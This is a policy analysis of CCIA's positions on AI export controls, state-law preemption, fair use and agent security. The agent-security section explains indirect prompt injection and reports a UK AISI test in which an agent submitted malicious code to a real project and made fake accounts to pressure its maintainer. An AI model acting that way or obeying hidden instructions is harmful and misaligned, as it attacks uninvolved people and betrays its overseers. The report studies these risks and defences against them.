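Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and CCIA is about time horizons. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027, so it placed great value on a lead of a year or two, even if some customers later bought Chinese chips. CCIA was more concerned with who would supply the world's data centres over the long run. Someone who expects slower progress in AI has more reason to agree with CCIA.

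### How the government dropped the rule

CCIA complained that the Biden administration had adopted the rule without hearing from the public. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and while the comment period was still open, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce should have reported its decision to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the refusal to enforce was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce therefore had to submit the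 refusal to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it could take effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the announcement suspended the rule's obligations for every company, with no further process to follow. The decision gave Congress grounds to claim a right of review but did not require Commerce to enforce the rule.

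The long gap also created uncertainty about older controls. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign offices. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement dated from 2023 and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered it.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

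CCIA therefore got the result it wanted, although US allies and much of the chip industry had asked for the same thing.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, packages ranging from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Industry consortia would propose the packages, and the government would help with financing and diplomacy. On 12 December 2025, CCIA responded to the department's request for views with its *Comments of the Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association*, signed by policy manager Gabriel Delsol.

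CCIA wanted the definition of the AI stack to include online services that give developers access to models, as well as devices such as smartphones, robots and connected vehicles. It reasoned that AI creates value when people use it, not only when a company trains a large model. That is true, but a definition this broad covers much of the technology industry, including CCIA members such as Apple, and makes it harder for officials to decide which exports need public support.

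On consortia, CCIA asked for flexibility:

- Companies could form temporary partnerships for particular projects.
- A single company could apply alone if it could deliver or integrate the whole stack.
- Companies from trusted foreign countries could join.
- Companies outside a chosen consortium could still seek government help for a competing bid.

The last request would protect smaller firms. The option to apply alone would mostly suit the largest firms, and it departs from the order's emphasis on consortia. It also conflicts somewhat with CCIA's advice that the programme should reduce customers' dependence on any single provider, because a customer who buys the chips, cloud service and model from one company will find it hard to leave unless the parts work with competitors' products. However, CCIA recommended judging proposals on such compatibility.

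CCIA's priority markets were the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, followed by Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and then emerging markets in Africa and the Americas. Richer markets would mainly need help with regulation, while poorer ones would need loans and other finance. CCIA warned that a programme limited to a few allies would leave the other markets to Chinese suppliers, the same argument it had made against the caps.

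In the filing, CCIA treated export controls as a condition of this trade and asked for them to be narrow. It wanted BIS to use its existing lists of trusted buyers and countries of concern, and to have enough resources to enforce the rules and issue licences quickly. This was more constructive than the 2024 letter, in which the associations cited BIS's lack of capacity only as an objection.

CCIA opposed requirements for chips to have continuous location tracking or "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. It said these would raise costs, damage customers' trust and send buyers elsewhere. The case against kill switches is strong, since a hostile government or criminal who gained control of one could shut down a data centre. But a chip that occasionally confirmed which country it was in would reveal much less than continuous tracking, and could help to detect the smuggling that Anthropic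 described. CCIA addressed only the most intrusive form of tracking and avoided the harder question of whether a limited check would be worthwhile.

CCIA also listed compute thresholds among the foreign rules that obstruct American exports, calling them "inaccurate proxies". It had not objected to them in its 2024 comment on the BIS reporting rule. The two positions can be reconciled, because a threshold can be good enough to trigger a report but too crude to trigger expensive obligations. But CCIA did not make that distinction, and a threshold's accuracy does not depend on which government sets it. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for capability and promised to consider better measures.

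### Chip bills and remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data centre. In its October 2025 comments to OSTP, CCIA warned about three bills in Congress, one of which dealt with this gap:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use of chips as well as their export. CCIA said it would reduce companies' ability to lease computing power.
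- The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern. CCIA said it would make chips scarcer and more expensive for US firms.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. CCIA made the same objection about supply and cost.

CCIA wrote only a few sentences about these bills and did not adequately explain its claim about the GAIN AI Act. A law that gives American buyers priority should make chips easier for them to get, at least at first. Lower foreign sales might eventually leave chipmakers with less money for new factories and designs, but CCIA did not make that argument.

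The House passed the remote access bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not then regard cloud computing services as exports. Ten months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS restricted remote access by attaching the restriction to the chip instead of the service. The exporter must get a licence if it knows that the data centre will serve large Chinese customers, and the data centre must get one if it takes on such customers later.

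Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or across several linked ones. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

The new rule is closer to CCIA's preferences than the AI Diffusion Rule was, because it has no worldwide caps and concentrates on countries of concern. But it also requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and CCIA had opposed a similar requirement in the 2024 cloud proposal. BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion. CCIA had named Malaysia and Singapore as priority markets less than a year earlier. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports, so the licence requirement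 mainly affects local operators and the companies that sell to them.

CCIA does not appear to have responded publicly to the rule by early December 2026, when the comment period was still open. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked data centres together.

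## What has CCIA asked of the Trump administration?

CCIA's requests went beyond export policy. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it sent the Trump administration three comments on domestic AI policy, covering the planned AI Action Plan, regulations that hold AI back, and the security of AI agents. In the first two, it asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. CCIA also wanted the administration to defend fair use, although judges will decide whether that doctrine covers AI training.

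### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. OSTP asked the public for ideas. CCIA (2025) replied on 15 March, the last day for comments, and named six priorities. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July.

| CCIA's priority | Treatment in the Plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient AI infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres and chip factories; a stronger electricity grid | Close |
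| Export controls and trade policy that protect security without overly restricting foreign markets | Promotion of American AI exports, but also stricter enforcement and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment | Partial |
| A unified national approach | Pressure on states through federal funding; no preemption law | Partial |
| Access to data, including fair use | Better scientific datasets; nothing on copyright | Weak |
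| Privacy protection that does not stifle AI | No new privacy protections | None |
| Protection for open-source AI | Encouragement of open-source and open-weight models | Close |

On the day of the release, CCIA (2025) welcomed the passages on infrastructure, exports, open-source models and AI security, and did not mention that copyright and privacy were missing. The export passages were less favorable to CCIA than its statement implied, because the White House told agencies to explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips. By December, CCIA was arguing against continuous location tracking.

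The third priority was the most far-reaching. According to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*, CCIA wanted federal law to fully preempt state laws on the development and deployment of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. States could still address local concerns and fill specific gaps in federal rules. CCIA also repeated its 2023 advice to rely on existing law and pass new legislation only for harms unique to AI.

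These positions are awkward to combine. If Congress took the advice and passed a short law on frontier models that did not require developers to report accidents, a state might require the reports itself. A developer could argue that Congress had chosen to leave accident reporting unregulated, and CCIA's "presumption of preemption" would favour the developer. Courts would probably have to settle such disputes one at a time, which would give companies less certainty than CCIA hoped for.

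The White House did not go as far as CCIA wanted. It told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider each state's AI rules when awarding it, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfere with its work. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", Construction Dive noted. Under this policy, a state law remains enforceable even if it costs the state a grant. A rich state can forgo the money, so the differences between states that CCIA complained about would persist.

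CCIA's request was common. TechTarget reports that Google, a CCIA member, asked for preemption of "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, and that OpenAI also complained about burdensome state laws.

### How the Plan compares with 10,068 responses

CCIA's submission is one of 10,068 responses posted on *Comments Received in Response to*, a web page of NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. Three studies have examined the responses.

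*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison with the finished Plan. It uses topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, to find what companies, academics and individuals wrote about, and then looks for the same topics in the Plan. The Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, rather than individuals' worries about the effect of AI on people's lives. This is useful evidence about emphasis, but two documents can share a topic and disagree about it. For example, the White House and CCIA both wrote about export controls but wanted somewhat different things.

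*AI in every home*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concentrated on about 755 comments from organisations. It found that the White House had taken up popular requests for AI education, energy and data-centre investment, and cooperation with industry. The White House had not taken up common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses. CCIA's requests did well in the first group and badly on copyright and privacy, much like the average organisation's.

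The third study, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), came out before the Plan. It used a language model to sort the responses by type of sender and by outlook, and concluded that industry wanted innovation, competitiveness and preemption, while civil society put more weight on accountability and democratic safeguards. However, the researchers told the model to count every trade association as civil society, whatever industry it represented. Under that rule, CCIA's comment would be grouped with those of universities and civil rights groups, while Google's would count as industry. The statistical part of the study therefore understates how much of the response came from business. A separate close reading of 45 submissions avoided this problem by putting six industry associations in their own group, but CCIA was not one of them.

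### Regulations that hold AI back

In September 2025, OSTP asked which federal regulations were obstructing AI. CCIA (2025) announced its reply on 28 October. In the filing, CCIA acknowledged that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" with negative effects on AI development. It complained mainly about the states, but also about possible future rules, including a planned import control on data-centre components.

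CCIA had tracked more than 1,100 proposed state AI laws in the latest legislative session, nearly 200 of which passed. It argued that each additional legal regime raises developers' costs, keeps new firms out, and takes money from research. This is plausible, because legal advice costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google. But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden. CCIA itself described the laws as "widely varying in effects", and it did not say how many of those that passed impose duties on AI developers. It also did not mention the most relevant law, California's SB 53, signed a month earlier, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

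CCIA's main example was a set of rules from California's privacy agency that let people opt out of automated processing for significant decisions. It called the rules disruptive, but they were not due to take effect until 2026 and 2027, so it could still say that it knew of no harmful rule in force. It also reported that the agency had replaced an earlier draft, which required risk assessments for all AI training, with a version CCIA considered "more reasonable". This suggests that companies can get a bad state rule corrected without help from Congress.

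CCIA compared the California rules with Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which it said allows people to opt out "in all decision-making circumstances". Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it has exceptions, such as explicit consent.

CCIA urged the administration to work with Congress on "at least partially preempting" state AI regulation. The law might cover only some subjects, but CCIA wanted states completely excluded from regulating the ones it did cover. It rejected a federal floor, which would let states add stricter rules as they can with the minimum wage, because companies would again face up to 50 sets of requirements.

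The filing ends with a more original proposal, that the government continually check whether its regulations work, as companies following the ISO 9000 quality standards do with their processes. CCIA added that a rule with large benefits should survive even if it slows AI a little. Regular reviews would also find rules that are too weak, so the idea does not favour industry in principle. But CCIA exaggerated when it claimed that the United States "lacks any process" for reviewing rules after they are made. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to review, within ten years, rules that have a significant effect on many small businesses. Agencies often do these reviews badly, which would have been a better argument for a new system.

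### Fair use and the price of a licence

Developers train large models on enormous numbers of texts and images, most of them under copyright. If training is fair use, developers don't need permission. US courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

CCIA told OSTP that licensing every work would be impossible because copyright arises automatically in every email and video, and many owners are untraceable. It also said licensing would be expensive, estimating that a hypothetical compulsory licence at $0.001 a work would cost "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" in total.

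| Works licensed | Cost at $0.001 each |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1 million |
| 10 billion | $10 million |
| 100 billion | $100 million |
| 1 trillion | $1 billion |

CCIA's total therefore implies tens or hundreds of billions of works. CCIA had just written that a model needs "billions if not trillions", which would cost from a few million dollars to more than a billion. A $100 million bill would be 0.1% of the $100 billion that CCIA says its members invest in research and development. It could stop a start-up, but it would hardly be "crippling" for Google or Meta.

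CCIA's examples are also odd. It imagined paying a tenth of a cent for *Great Expectations* and the same for all of Van Gogh's work. Dickens died in 1870 and Van Gogh in 1890, so their work is out of copyright and developers can use it for free.

CCIA's argument about administration is much better. Finding an author and sending them a tenth of a cent would cost far more than the payment itself. Rights holders can answer that nobody has to pay authors individually. Radio stations play millions of songs under blanket licences from collecting societies, which divide the money among their members. Blanket licences work less well for anonymous posts, but they could cover most professional writers, musicians and publishers.

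In the Action Plan consultation, rights holders replied that AI companies can afford to pay, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Many individual commenters feared that unpaid copying would give creative people less reason to produce new work.

The courts have not settled the matter. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training. The judge in Meta's case stressed that the writers suing Meta had presented weak evidence and that similar copying would often be illegal, because a flood of machine-written books could damage the market for human ones. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, its competitor. The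 court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 a book. At CCIA's hypothetical rate, the same money would license 1.5 trillion works. The payment was compensation for how Anthropic had obtained the copies, not for training on them.

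### AI agents

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked how to secure AI agents. CCIA replied on 9 March with the most technical of the three filings.

Agents' use of online tools creates new risks. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a product review, and an agent that reads the text may obey them. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. CCIA recommended training models to ignore such instructions and limiting what an agent can do in case the training fails. For instance, an agent that only reads reports should not be able to edit or delete them. Agents from different companies should prove their identity to each other before they make a booking or share data.

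On human oversight, CCIA proposed that people approve consequential actions, such as transferring money or changing a system, but not routine ones, such as looking up information. Requiring an assistant to ask permission to open every document would bring little benefit. But the line between the two kinds of action is less clear than CCIA suggested, because agents encounter hidden instructions when they look up information. CCIA also accepted later review for some highly autonomous systems when real-time approval is impractical, although such a review cannot undo an irreversible action, even if it assigns blame.

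CCIA wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to industry, citing aviation, where regulators have moved towards performance-based rules. This would let companies adopt better defences without waiting for a rule change, but regulators would need to be able to measure the outcomes they set. In the same filing, CCIA wrote that evaluation methods for agents "are in their infancy" and that the lack of standard tests was holding back adoption. Until good tests exist, prescribed methods such as minimum permissions may be the only requirements an inspector can check. To address this, CCIA asked the government to support free, open-source testing tools, which would benefit small companies most, and named the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect as a template.

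CCIA also complained that recent headlines had overstated what agents can do, referring to stories about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and whether its users might become conscious. It said such systems match patterns and have no "independent agency".

The UK AI Security Institute later described a more practical concern in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, and it reported no resulting harm. The incident does not refute CCIA's point about consciousness, but it shows that the point offers little reassurance, since an agent can attack a stranger's project whether or not it is conscious.

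The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often recognised, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful. This result favours the parts of CCIA's advice that do not depend on the model's judgement. The attack would have been much harder for an agent that lacked permission to open accounts, or that needed a person's approval before sending code to outsiders.

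### The dispute over state laws

Opponents of preemption object most strongly to removing state laws before anything is ready to replace them. Alvarez (2025) argued against preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), Axios said that year's congressional proposal would override most state AI laws without adding any federal regulatory framework. Many Democrats would accept a federal law, but only if it set minimum standards that states could exceed.

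CCIA's reply is mainly economic. S&P Global (2025) reported CCIA's estimate that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. State AI laws mostly bind private companies, so savings of $60 billion a year would have to reach the Treasury indirectly, through lower prices on government purchases or higher tax revenue from faster growth. Both are very hard to forecast over a decade.

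The cost argument is strongest for rules about how developers build a model, because nobody can train a separate frontier model for each state. It is weaker for rules about using AI in insurance or hiring, where companies already deal with different state laws. CCIA's March 2025 proposal mostly addressed rules about building models, but its October request was broader, seeking preemption of "state AI regulation".

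Congress has twice rejected federal preemption of state AI laws. In summer 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on those laws from the budget bill, and in December the leadership left preemption out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order calling for a national framework. The order told his advisers to prepare a preemption law with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state procurement, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then and says no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

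The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) lists several elements that CCIA had wanted: preemption of state laws on developers' liability, no compulsory licences for training data, and no new regulatory agency. The law firm Proskauer notes that the administration asked Congress to act by the end of the year.

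A compromise seemed possible that summer. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

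Since then, the debate has moved away from CCIA's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. CCIA had warned OSTP about this outcome, in which federal rules set a minimum that states can exceed. The administration has also become stricter. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

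The Congress elected in November may go further, but Trump could veto what it passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will lead to a light-touch compromise. The threat could just as easily result in no law at all. Meanwhile, state legislatures were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).
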